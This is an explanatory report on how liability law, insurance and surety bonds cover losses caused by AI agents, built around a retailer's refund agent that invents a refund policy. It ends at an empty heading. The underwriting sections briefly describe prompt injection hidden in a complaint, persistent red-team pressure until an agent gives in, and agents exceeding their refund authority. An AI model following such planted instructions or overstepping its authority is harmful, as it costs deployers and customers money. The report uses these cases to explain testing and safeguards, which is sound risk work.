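# Insurance and Surety Bonds for Risks from Deploying Advanced AI

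## How insurance and surety bonds pay for harm done by AI systems

Insurance and surety bonds are contracts that secure money for a loss before it occurs. An insurer agrees to cover a possible loss in return for a premium, the price of the policy. A surety guarantees that a company will meet an obligation. If the company doesn't, the surety pays and then recovers the money from the company. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) dates modern marine insurance to fourteenth-century Italy. *The Importance of Surety Bonds in Construction*, a brochure from the Surety & Fidelity Association of America, traces suretyship to a Mesopotamian clay tablet of about 2750 BC, which records a merchant's guarantee that one farmer would tend another's fields.

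Insurance and surety bonds have only recently been used for artificial intelligence, largely in response to AI agents. Trout and colleagues define these as systems built on large language models (software trained on vast amounts of text) that take instructions in ordinary language, make plans and carry them out with little or no human oversight. An agent can place orders, move money or change software, so its mistakes can cost people money before anyone has checked its work.

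### The refund agent

For example, an online appliance retailer might buy an AI agent from a software vendor to answer customers and issue refunds. The vendor built the agent on a model rented from another firm. The retailer is the deployer, the company that puts the AI system to use. The firm that trained the model is the developer.

One Friday the agent starts telling customers that if they buy a new appliance, they can return their old one within 90 days for a full refund. The retailer has no such policy. By Monday, 2,000 customers have each spent $500 they would otherwise have kept, and the retailer refuses to pay the refunds, so together they have lost $1 million.

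The figures are invented, but similar errors have happened. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a support bot at Cursor, a maker of coding software, told a developer in April 2025 about a one-device limit that the company had never set. In an earlier case that reached a tribunal, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot in November 2022 about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but the airline's actual policy ruled out claims after travel.

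### Who may be liable

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it could not be held liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care where that failure foreseeably harms someone. When the claim concerns a careless statement, the claimant has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

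A small-claims tribunal's ruling does not bind other courts, and Air Canada had filed neither the contract terms it relied on nor any evidence about the fare. PYMNTS therefore overstates the ruling when it reads it as establishing that companies are liable for their AI systems' statements. Still, the reasoning applies easily to the retailer, whose customers had no more reason than Moffatt to double-check the answer.

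A Chinese court reached the opposite result on facts that look similar. According to Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case*, a chatbot gave a user a wrong campus address and "promised" ¥100,000 if it was mistaken. In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise did not bind the provider and that an error without fault creates no liability. The Canadian decision also depended on fault, since the tribunal found Air Canada careless and did not enforce the chatbot's promise as a contract. The facts differed too, because the Chinese defendant ran a general-purpose app, whereas Air Canada's chatbot was describing Air Canada's own rules.

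The customers might also sue the developer, or the vendor for selling an agent it had not tested properly. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) expect that under American law, liability for an AI system's lack of ability or pursuit of the wrong goal will generally fall on developers and providers. They add that users may also be liable if they knew or should have known the system's limits and deployed it in an unreasonably dangerous way. Claims against the vendor or developer seem more plausible for physical injuries than for lost refunds, because courts are often reluctant to make a company pay for the purely financial losses of people it never dealt with.

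Product liability also applies to physical injury. It makes a commercial seller pay for harm from a defective product even if the seller took care. Suppose a customer reports that her heater smells of burning and asks for a refund. The agent replies that the heater is safe to use until a courier collects it, and the heater then sets fire to her flat.

In the European Union, her claim would fall under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which counts software as a product. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property that the victim does not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. The vendor could be liable as the manufacturer of the agent, and the developer as the manufacturer of a defective component. The retailer might also be liable if it presented the agent under its own name, because that would make it a manufacturer under the directive. If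 several firms are liable, the victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them.

The recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the pre-publication text of the same law, treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers, even when they supply the software over the internet, but exclude mere information from the definition of a product. A defendant could therefore argue that a bad answer about a heater is only information. The answer is probably better understood as the result of a defect in the software, but the text does not settle the question, and courts could have trouble with it.

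The recitals do settle the refund case. Pure economic loss does not trigger liability under the directive, so the 2,000 customers get nothing from it. There is no European AI liability law to fall back on either, because the Commission withdrew its proposal for one in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Claims of this kind therefore rest on national law.

The new rules apply to products that firms first sell or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older products. Member states must write the rules into national law by 9 December. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a commentary from the law firm Jones Day, reports that by June only Hungary had done so, while ten other states had published drafts. Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, although its government expected to meet the deadline, according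 to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Delays matter to claimants because a directive alone does not give one private party rights against another. In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on a proposal to treat software and AI systems as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### Where the contracts leave the loss

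Apart from their liability to the injured person, the firms have also agreed among themselves who pays. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. Under these terms, the customer is responsible for judging whether the model's outputs suit its purpose. Anthropic promises to defend its customers against outside claims only when those claims concern intellectual property.

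The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* has a similar cap, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. It also requires the customer to cover third-party claims against OpenAI related to the applications the customer has built, and the cap does not apply to that duty. If the retailer's customers sued OpenAI over an agent that used its model, the vendor could have to pay OpenAI's costs.

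For example, suppose the retailer pays the vendor $120,000 a year, the vendor pays the developer $60,000, and both contracts cap liability at a year's fees. After paying its customers the full $1 million, the retailer can recover at most $120,000 from the vendor, which can recover at most $60,000 from the developer. The retailer bears the remaining $880,000, and more if it cannot prove that the vendor broke the contract.

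Caps bind only the firms that agreed to them. The directive expressly bars a liable firm from using one against an injured person, so the owner of the burnt flat could collect in full from the developer. National law determines what the firms can then claim from each other, and a cap may still limit those claims. Under these terms, the deployer, which usually knows least about how the model works, has the most obvious need for cover.

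### One claim under two contracts

The retailer could buy a liability policy, or it could buy a bond guaranteeing that it will honor the refunds its agent promises.

| | Liability insurance | Surety bond |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The insurer and the insured (the retailer) | The surety, the principal (the retailer) and the obligee (the customers, or an agency acting for them) |
| What triggers payment | A loss that the policy covers | The principal's failure to meet the guaranteed obligation |
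| Most that the outside firm pays | The limit | The penal sum |
| Who bears the final loss | The insurer, above any deductible and up to the limit | The principal, or the surety if the principal cannot repay |
| What the premium buys | Transfer of the loss to the insurer | The surety's guarantee, which works like credit |

The retailer's policy has a limit of $2 million and a deductible of $50,000, the part of a loss that the retailer keeps. In this example, the policy covers errors by AI agents, which some policies now exclude. The retailer reports the customers' demands, and the insurer settles them for $1 million, paying $950,000 of it. The insurer cannot ask the retailer for that money back, however profitable the retailer is, but it can charge more next year or decline to renew. It can also take over the retailer's claim against the vendor, a right called subrogation, but the $120,000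 cap on that claim still applies.

If the retailer has a bond with a penal sum of $1 million, the agent's error alone does not trigger it. If the retailer pays the refunds, it has met its obligation and the surety owes nothing. The customers have a claim on the bond only if the retailer refuses to pay or cannot. The surety investigates the claim before settling it. In construction, where these bonds are most familiar, the surety may then be able to help the failing contractor, find a replacement or pay the penal sum, but here the obvious choice is to pay.

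If the surety pays the customers $1 million and spends $40,000 on the investigation, it demands $1.04 million from the retailer, which has signed an indemnity agreement promising to repay the surety's claims and costs. A solvent retailer therefore pays for the whole loss as well as the premium. If the retailer has gone bankrupt and its creditors receive 20 cents on the dollar, the surety recovers $208,000 and loses $832,000.

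These different outcomes explain the prices. An insurer expects claims and charges for them, which is called loss pricing. If two in every hundred such retailers suffered this loss each year, the insurer would expect to pay $19,000 per policy and would have to charge more than that. A surety instead practices loss avoidance, accepting only applicants from whom it expects almost no net loss. The construction brochure puts premiums at 0.5% to 3% of the contract price. At 1% of the penal sum, the retailer's bond would bring in $10,000, so the one bankruptcy above would use up the premiums from 83 such bonds. This is why sureties choose their principals so carefully, although construction rates should not be read as a forecast for AI.

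A bond leaves the retailer with the loss, so a retailer usually buys one because someone else requires it, such as a licensing agency or a large business customer. The brochure calls a bond a risk transfer mechanism. That is accurate for the obligee, because the surety takes on the risk that the retailer will refuse to pay or go bankrupt, but the bond transfers very little of the retailer's own risk. The bond would also be useless if the agent paid refunds to fraudsters, because the retailer would be the victim, though insurance can cover such losses.

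### Moral hazard, adverse selection and empty pockets

Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. For example, the retailer stops paying staff to check large refunds once it is insured. A bond preserves more of that incentive, at least while the retailer can afford to repay the surety. Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier applicants to seek more cover when the insurer cannot tell them apart from safer ones. If the insurer charges every retailer the same price, those that know their agents make frequent mistakes buy the most insurance.

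A firm is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. A vendor with $300,000 in assets, for example, cannot pay a $1 million judgment. Weil and colleagues raise the same problem for people who misuse AI, and their extreme case is a terrorist group that no damages award would deter. The EU directive allows, but does not require, member states to use compensation schemes for victims of defective products when the liable firms are insolvent or no longer exist. Under an insurance policy or surety bond, a solvent firm agrees in advance to pay for harm that the judgment-proof firm could not pay for itself.

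### Ordinary, systemic and catastrophic losses

The refund error is an ordinary loss. It hits one company, and an insurer can spread $950,000 across its other policyholders without much trouble.

A systemic loss hits many firms at once. Trout and colleagues report that over 80% of deployments depend on just three model providers, so one faulty update could cause the same refund error at a thousand retailers. Each claim would be no larger than before, but an insurer covering all of them would owe $950 million for one weekend. A surety could demand repayment from each retailer, but a loss of that size would bankrupt some of them, so the surety would recover a smaller share of what it paid just when it had the most bonds to pay.

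By one definition, a loss is catastrophic when it is more than the responsible firm can pay. Trout and colleagues instead define catastrophes by size, as insurers do, with a threshold somewhere in the hundreds of millions of dollars. They expect private insurers to withstand losses in the low tens of billions, though with strain, and to need government support for larger ones. The definitions differ for small firms, since a $1 million loss can ruin a vendor but be an ordinary claim for its insurer. Under either definition, the insurer pays only up to the policy limit, and the surety only up to the bond's penal sum. Victims bear the rest if the responsible firm has no money left.

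Trout and colleagues' suggestions for covering the largest losses include catastrophe bonds, which differ from surety bonds despite the similar name. An insurer raises money from investors, who receive interest and get their money back unless a defined disaster occurs during the bond's term, such as a failure at a model provider that costs insurers more than $1 billion. If the disaster occurs, the insurer uses the money to pay claims, and the investors lose some or all of it. Unlike a surety bond, a catastrophe bond doesn't guarantee another company's performance, and no one has to repay the investors for their losses. The "principal" of a catastrophe bond is the sum invested, rather than the company whose obligation a surety guarantees.

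## Finding which AI losses existing policies cover

A company that starts using an AI agent usually holds several insurance policies already, and most of them don't mention AI. To find out what they cover, the company can list the losses the agent could cause, match each one to the policy most likely to cover it, and read that policy's definitions and exclusions. Any loss that no policy clearly covers is a gap.

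### Checking the retailer's policies

In the refund example, the retailer had a policy that covered errors by AI agents. Suppose instead that it has only ordinary business policies, none of which mentions AI. Its list might look like this:

| Possible loss | Policy to check | Is the loss covered? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent invents a refund policy, and 2,000 customers claim $1 million | Professional liability, also called errors and omissions | Perhaps, if answering customers counts as a professional service |
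| The agent calls a faulty heater safe, and the heater burns down a flat | General liability | Probably |
| The agent falsely tells customers that a rival's heaters catch fire | General liability, under "personal and advertising injury" | Probably |
| An attacker's message tricks the agent into revealing customers' data | Cyber | Probably, but the insurer may deny that this was unauthorized access |
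| Fraudsters talk the agent into paying refunds | Crime | Uncertain, because the wording may require that someone deceived an employee |
| Shareholders sue the directors for failing to supervise the agent | Directors and officers | Probably |
| The agent stops working for a weekend, and the retailer loses sales | Property or cyber | Rarely under property cover, which normally requires physical damage, but perhaps under cyber |

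The $1 million loss is the hardest to match to an existing policy. According to an article in the National Law Review, general liability insurance covers accidental bodily injury and property damage, along with personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. But the retailer's customers lost only money. Cyber insurance is also a poor fit, because nobody attacked the retailer. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* describes a study in which the insurance economist Martin Eling notes that cyber losses often begin with an outside attack, whereas an AI system can cause harm when no one has compromised it.

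The remaining option is professional liability insurance, which may cover some wrong chatbot answers, according to IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*. But an appliance shop may never have bought it, and if it has, the insurer can argue that a chatbot's answer isn't a professional service.

Older exclusions can also defeat the claim. If the customers sue over a broken promise rather than a careless statement, the insurer might rely on an exclusion for liabilities that the retailer took on by contract. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* lists several older exclusions, including those for professional services and technology, and argues that policyholders should worry about them more than about the new AI exclusions. That seems right for the refund error, since the retailer may have no cover for its largest loss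 even if its policies contain no AI exclusion.

The heater fire fits general liability much better, but many general liability policies exclude professional services. The retailer's insurers could therefore disagree about whether safety advice is a professional service.

### Silent coverage

Any coverage a policy provides for AI losses is called silent if the policy neither names nor excludes AI, and affirmative if it expressly names those losses. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is silent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports a similar figure from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance and calls the risk "largely unpriced". Both firms earn money from AI coverage, and some people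 in the industry consider such warnings part of a sales campaign, so the exact share is doubtful. A high share is still plausible because insurers wrote most standard policies before businesses had AI agents.

Silent coverage can help a policyholder, because a broadly worded policy covers new causes of familiar injuries. But Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* points out that a business may learn only after a loss that its insurer disputes coverage, or may wrongly assume it isn't covered and never file a claim.

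General liability insurers don't currently model or price AI risks, according to a report described by Carrier Management (2026), so they have taken on these risks without charging for them. Joe Lam of Verisk, which supplies insurers with data and standard policy wording, told Insurance Journal (2026) that insurers have to be willing to accept an exposure for the premium they collect. He said that without exclusions, some might refuse to insure the customer at all.

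AI can also spread familiar mistakes to more people. Another National Law Review article compares an employee's bad email, which reaches one customer, with a chatbot's bad answer, which may reach thousands. Insurers often can't see which models their customers run or how the customers control them, and they fear that one faulty model could lead to claims under many policies at once.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with "silent cyber", the cyber losses that fell under policies written for other risks. Insurers later ended this silent coverage. After the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, the Lloyd's of London insurance market began requiring policies to state whether they covered cyber losses.

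### What the ISO forms remove

Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy forms that insurers across the United States use. In July 2025 it published optional exclusions for generative AI, with a January 2026 edition date. An insurer can attach one to a customer's policy, usually at renewal. The three main forms remove different parts of a business's liability cover:

- **CG 40 47** removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
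- **CG 40 48** removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate form of cover for products and completed operations, meaning goods a firm has sold or work it has finished.

CG 40 47 would probably remove the retailer's cover for both the burnt flat and the rival's lawsuit. CG 40 48 would remove cover only for the lawsuit. CG 35 08 would matter if the retailer had insured its products separately. None of the three affects cover for the $1 million in refunds, because general liability insurance doesn't cover purely financial losses anyway.

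ISO defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The refund agent clearly meets that definition. An older program that only scores transactions for fraud may or may not meet it, depending on whether a score counts as a "response". Verisk is considering further optional exclusions, including one for AI agents.

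### Absolute exclusions and linking words

Some insurers have written much broader exclusions. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to professional liability, directors and officers, and fiduciary policies (which cover people who manage benefit plans). It excludes claims linked to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone, even if the policyholder did not use AI. It also excludes claims over statements about AI and over failing to spot content that someone else made with AI.

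Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* notes that Berkley's definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. That definition would include software that businesses used for years before chatbots.

An absolute exclusion could hurt the retailer more than any of the ISO forms, because it would apply to the professional liability policy, which is the retailer's best chance of recovering the $1 million. Narrower exclusions in the same kind of policy could have the same effect. For example, Hamilton Select excludes professional liability claims "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*.

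The words that connect AI to the loss can matter as much as the definition. An exclusion of claims "for" AI-generated statements would probably apply to the rival's lawsuit, which is about a false statement, but might not apply to a claim for a burnt flat. If the exclusion covers claims "arising out of" AI-generated statements, the insurer has a good argument for denying both claims, because the fire also followed from a statement, the agent's assurance that the heater was safe.

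The phrase "arising out of" can exclude even more losses. If the agent writes the wrong weight on a delivery note and a courier therefore drops the heater on a customer's foot, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, even though a clerk could have made the same mistake. Having a person check the agent's work might not preserve coverage. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* gives an example in which an AI-assisted drawing contributes to a structural failure and an insurer may invoke the exclusion even though project staff approved the drawing.

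Policyholders can contest AI exclusions on several grounds. American courts generally read exclusions narrowly and resolve ambiguity against the insurer. Policyholder Pulse, which argues the policyholder's side, adds that an insurer usually has to defend an entire lawsuit if the policy potentially covers any claim in it. Courts have also refused to apply exclusions in ways that would eliminate the cover the customer bought, and this argument grows stronger as AI becomes part of everything a business does. These are good reasons to pursue a claim, but clear policy wording would protect policyholders better. As of July 2026, no leading case had shown how courts would interpret the AI exclusions.

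The date of the harm may also matter, because many general liability policies cover harm that happens during the policy period, even if the claim comes years later. A 2024 policy could cover an AI-related injury that happened that year, even if the insurer has added exclusions to later policies.

### How far the exclusions have spread

Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions through 31 July 2026, up from zero in mid-2025. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that 2,369 of these were already in force. The records came from the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota.

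The 2,369 records include exclusions filed for umbrella policies, small-business packages, and errors and omissions cover, although Bloomberg Law describes them all as exclusions for general liability policies. An insurer that files in 20 states can create 20 records or more, so the total is not a count of insurers or customers. A filing in force allows an insurer to use the exclusion, but the insurer may still leave it off a particular policy.

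AIG automatically adopts ISO's standard forms, which gives it the option to use the AI exclusions, but it told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" them, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Chubb has the same option. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout of the exclusions as limited. However, the filings omit surplus lines, the part of the American market where insurers can cover unusual risks without state approval of their forms, so exclusions may be more common there.

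For RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson examined databases of AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and the policy forms that insurers had filed with state regulators. Misinformation was the most common type of incident, and most lawsuits were intellectual property disputes. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports that what appears to be the same study covered 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, and that companies that only deploy AI barely appeared in them.

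That last finding shouldn't reassure the retailer much, because a loss it settles by quietly paying customers will probably never appear in a lawsuit or an incident database. Many of the copyright suits are about how developers trained their models, so they don't help an appliance retailer decide what to insure.

RAND sorts insurers by whether they cover AI losses, exclude them or do neither. Hinton (2026) explains in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that Romanosky and Robinson used insurers' filings to identify those that exclude AI losses, then inferred by elimination which ones do neither. Hinton concludes that most of the market has chosen not to declare a position, but the method can't show that this was a choice, since an insurer that has filed nothing may not have considered AI yet.

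### Marsh's objection

In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs the brokerage business of Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI risks would be a "backward step" and would lead to more disputes. Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions. Studer accepted, however, that AI agents and autonomous decisions create some "genuinely novel exposures" that brokers, insurers and clients need to manage together.

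Studer's main argument to investors was that AI is often only a new version of an existing risk and will become impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). On the same call, Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, pointed to "very limited claim activity to date". The shortage of claims is weaker support than it sounds, because it also leaves insurers with little evidence for setting prices.

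Marsh negotiates on behalf of buyers, so it has an interest in keeping cover broad, but its argument is convincing for the heater and the courier. Insurers have long covered fires and injured feet at appliance retailers, and the retailer has paid for that cover. An exclusion that applies because software wrote a message removes much more than the unpriced part of the risk. The insurers have a better case on the refund error. An employee who misunderstood the refund policy would probably have misled a few customers before a colleague noticed, whereas the agent misled 2,000 over a weekend.

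### AI insurance on sale in late 2026

If the retailer can't get clear wording in its existing policies, it can look for affirmative coverage. Leung and colleagues surveyed what was available in May 2026. They compared each of 55 threats, such as false output and deepfake fraud, with each of 26 insurance products and exclusions, for a total of 1,430 pairings. Three people independently judged each pairing from public material and resolved disagreements by discussion.

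| Position | Pairings | Share of the 461 with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmatively covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not applicable | 969 | – |

These results are compatible with Aon's estimate that over 90% of covered AI risk is silent, because Leung and colleagues counted each pairing once, however many customers the product had, and 14 of their 26 entries were products or endorsements offering AI cover. They also counted a threat as covered if the seller's marketing named it, though the policy wording might support far fewer claims, so they treat the affirmative share as an upper bound.

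Insurers don't necessarily cover the most common threats. In a companion study of 3,054 public incidents, seven insurance products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Part of this mismatch may come from the incident data, since a model that slowly gets worse is unlikely to make the news.

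The refund error is easier to insure. Eight of the products expressly cover hallucination (false output that an AI system presents as fact), but they differ in who can buy them and what triggers payment.

Testudo sells cover, backed by Lloyd's insurers, for businesses that use other companies' AI systems. Its policy covers a third party's financial loss from errors or misstatements in AI output, which closely matches the customers' claim. It also covers injury, property damage, defamation and unintended disclosure of data. When Testudo announced the product, it said it would not yet insure developers, or vendors that customize a model to build their own system. So the retailer could apply, but its vendor probably couldn't.

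Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, would suit the vendor better. It covers a vendor's guarantee to customers that its agent will perform to a stated standard. For example, the vendor might guarantee that the agent describes refund policies correctly 99% of the time. If the agent fell short, the vendor would owe the retailer the amount set in the guarantee, and Munich Re would cover that payment. The retailer would receive no more than that amount, which could be much less than $1 million.

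AIUC covers hallucination, data leaks and intellectual property infringement by AI agents, and it ties its cover to an audit. Armilla, another specialist backed by Lloyd's insurers, covers model errors and agent failures. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB began selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March 2026. Other products are narrower. For example, Coalition's deepfake endorsement pays for the response to a deepfake, but a company that sent money to the fraudster would have to rely on its crime policy to cover that loss.

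Affirmative policies also have gaps. Bloomberg Law warns that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. The retailer could end up uninsured if it declares an agent that answers questions and later lets it issue refunds, or if the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one, which the retailer might not know about. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain, and few users of large language models could be confident of explaining theirs. Before buying, the retailer should ask whether updates are covered automatically and how quickly it has to report a change.

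The limits are more than enough for a loss like the retailer's. A Munich Re spokesman said in October 2026 that the company's maximum was $50 million. Leung and colleagues listed the same limit for AIUC in May, and $25 million for Armilla, which had raised its limit in January.

These sums are small for the largest developers. In 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That is six times the largest limit above, but only a fifth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money to cover its own losses. A year later George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, said that the biggest AI companies were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody was selling it.

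## Screening an applicant for AI insurance

Before an insurer sells any of these policies, its underwriter has to decide whether to insure the applicant. Suppose the vendor that built the refund agent applies for $2 million of liability cover. The underwriter would usually start with an application form, then examine the agent's permissions and safeguards, and ask for tests. The underwriter would then offer cover, offer it with conditions, or refuse.

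Insurers screen applicants mainly because of adverse selection. Suppose half the vendors of AI refund agents check every change before release, and each costs an insurer $10,000 a year in claims. The other half don't, and each costs $50,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone at least $30,000 a year to cover its claims. That is three times what a careful vendor costs, so many careful vendors go without insurance, and the insurer is left collecting $30,000 each from customers who mostly cost it $50,000.

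Trout and colleagues consider this danger high for AI agents, because applicants know far more than insurers do and similar-looking agents can carry very different risks. They cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from models of similar age and ability. The results varied widely, apparently because the developers had installed different safeguards.

### The application form

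Besides the usual questions about revenue and customers, Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether the agent deals with the public, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how often a person reviews its work, and how open-ended its job is. They think some of the most useful answers are about who manages AI risk at the company, what powers that person has, and whether they can explain the agent's main safeguards.

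The answers give the underwriter a rough idea of how much could go wrong. They also identify applicants the insurer doesn't want to cover. Testudo, for example, would probably turn the vendor away because it customizes another firm's model.

A form does little to reduce adverse selection, because a careless vendor can tick "we test every release" as easily as a careful one, and may even believe it. The insurer might contest a later claim over the false answer, but by then it has taken on the bad risk. Trout and colleagues add that an annual form describes the company on one day, while the AI agent may change every month.

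Underwriters' general impressions may not be much better. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different firms, and underwriters presumably reject some of the worst applicants, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

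### What the agent is allowed to do

The underwriter next needs a description of the particular system, including its model, instructions, data, tools and spending limits. In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response argues that assessing the underlying model can't establish whether a deployment built on it has suitable controls. This seems right, since another company could use the same model for an agent that only summarizes documents and can't pay anyone.

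One quick check is the "rule of two", which Trout and colleagues describe. An agent should have at most two of these powers: processing untrusted input, reading non-public data, and communicating externally or making important changes. The refund agent has all three, since it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds. A fraudster could hide an instruction in a complaint, and the agent might follow it. The underwriter could refuse the application, or ask the vendor to limit the agent to drafting refunds, which a clerk would then release.

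AIUC's submission describes a similar case, in which an agent attempts an unauthorized refund. The company would restrict the agent to approved payment tools, limit the size or rate of its transactions, and log every tool call. It could also require human approval for sensitive actions. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority.

These controls should work well against fraudsters, but they wouldn't have stopped the agent from inventing the 90-day policy. The promises it made that weekend caused a $1 million loss without it paying anyone. An underwriter who looks only at permissions would miss the retailer's largest exposure.

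### Safeguards and the AIUC-1 audit

AIUC launched its AIUC-1 standard for AI agents in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society. Its prescribed measures to prevent hallucination include filters that check whether source documents support an answer. Such a filter might have blocked the 90-day offer after comparing it with the retailer's real policy.

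Other frameworks ask for less, according to Trout and colleagues. The AI Risk Management Framework from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends safeguards against hallucination but is voluntary. ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI across an organization, doesn't mention hallucination at all. (This ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, not the Insurance Services Office that wrote the exclusions.)

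David Meyer of AIUC said on *The Trust Gap in AI*, an episode of the podcast Security & GRC Decoded, that certification takes about eight weeks. AIUC tests the agent for the first four, and an outside auditor then checks the company's policies and code. Rajiv Dattani, AIUC's co-founder, added that companies often need six months to prepare. Sensiba, one of the auditors, says it must review production code, configuration and logs. The audit can therefore catch a vendor that described a filter on its form but never switched it on, or one that keeps no usable logs.

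Dattani said that insurers at Lloyd's had worked with AIUC to create a professional liability policy for certified companies. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says it was the first to buy insurance backed by AIUC-1, according to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*. ElevenLabs's certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures.

The certificate is imperfect evidence. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor chooses both the auditor and the agent to certify. A vendor could certify its simplest agent and sell a riskier one, so the underwriter has to check that the version it is insuring is covered by the certificate.

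Zeltser's more serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took payment from the companies they rated. According to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by Schellman, the first accredited auditor, AIUC also helps applicants fix shortcomings before it tests them. AIUC's Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test cars. AIUC is independent of the vendor in that sense, but it still earns money when the vendor passes.

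Dattani answers that insurers pay AIUC for its test data when a certified company buys cover, which gives AIUC a strong reason to keep the standard strict. This is only partly convincing, because AIUC also charges for certification, and if Lloyd's insurers bear most of the claims, a lax standard might not hurt AIUC until years after it collected the fees. He said AIUC still tests in-house because it is hard to know whether someone else has tested properly, although it plans to let others do the testing too. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that governments license independent verifiers instead.

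AIUC also sells the services that its researchers recommend. Trout and colleagues' paper lists four authors who work there, including Trout, although its disclosure gives the number as three. Co-authors from outside AIUC checked whether the paper's comparison of standards was fair. The case for testing agents before insuring them holds regardless of who does the testing, but the paper's suggestion that a certificate like AIUC-1 could supply most of what an underwriter needs calls for more caution.

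### Performance tests and red teaming

Tests help with adverse selection because a careless vendor can't pass them just by saying the right thing. Trout and colleagues describe several kinds. Benchmarks put the same questions to many models, which makes the models easy to compare but provides little information about one deployment. A performance evaluation would give the refund agent realistic customer questions and count its wrong answers. In red teaming, testers try to make the agent misbehave, for example by talking it into a refund it shouldn't give. They should keep such conversations going, because an agent that refuses the first request often agrees by the tenth. If several agents work together, testers can also corrupt the output of one to see whether the others catch the error.

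Armilla relies heavily on testing. Its chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, told Reuters (2025) that the company's past tests let it estimate how likely an AI system is to fail and what the failure would cost, without years of claims data. The Lloyd's profile *Armilla AI* lists model evaluation, audits and due diligence among the company's capabilities, and Armilla's website states that cover takes effect only after the applicant has met all underwriting requirements. Armilla's test records could help it estimate how often systems fail. It is less clear how they could predict the cost, which also depends on how many people rely on the error and what a court awards them.

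### What 3,000 clean tests prove

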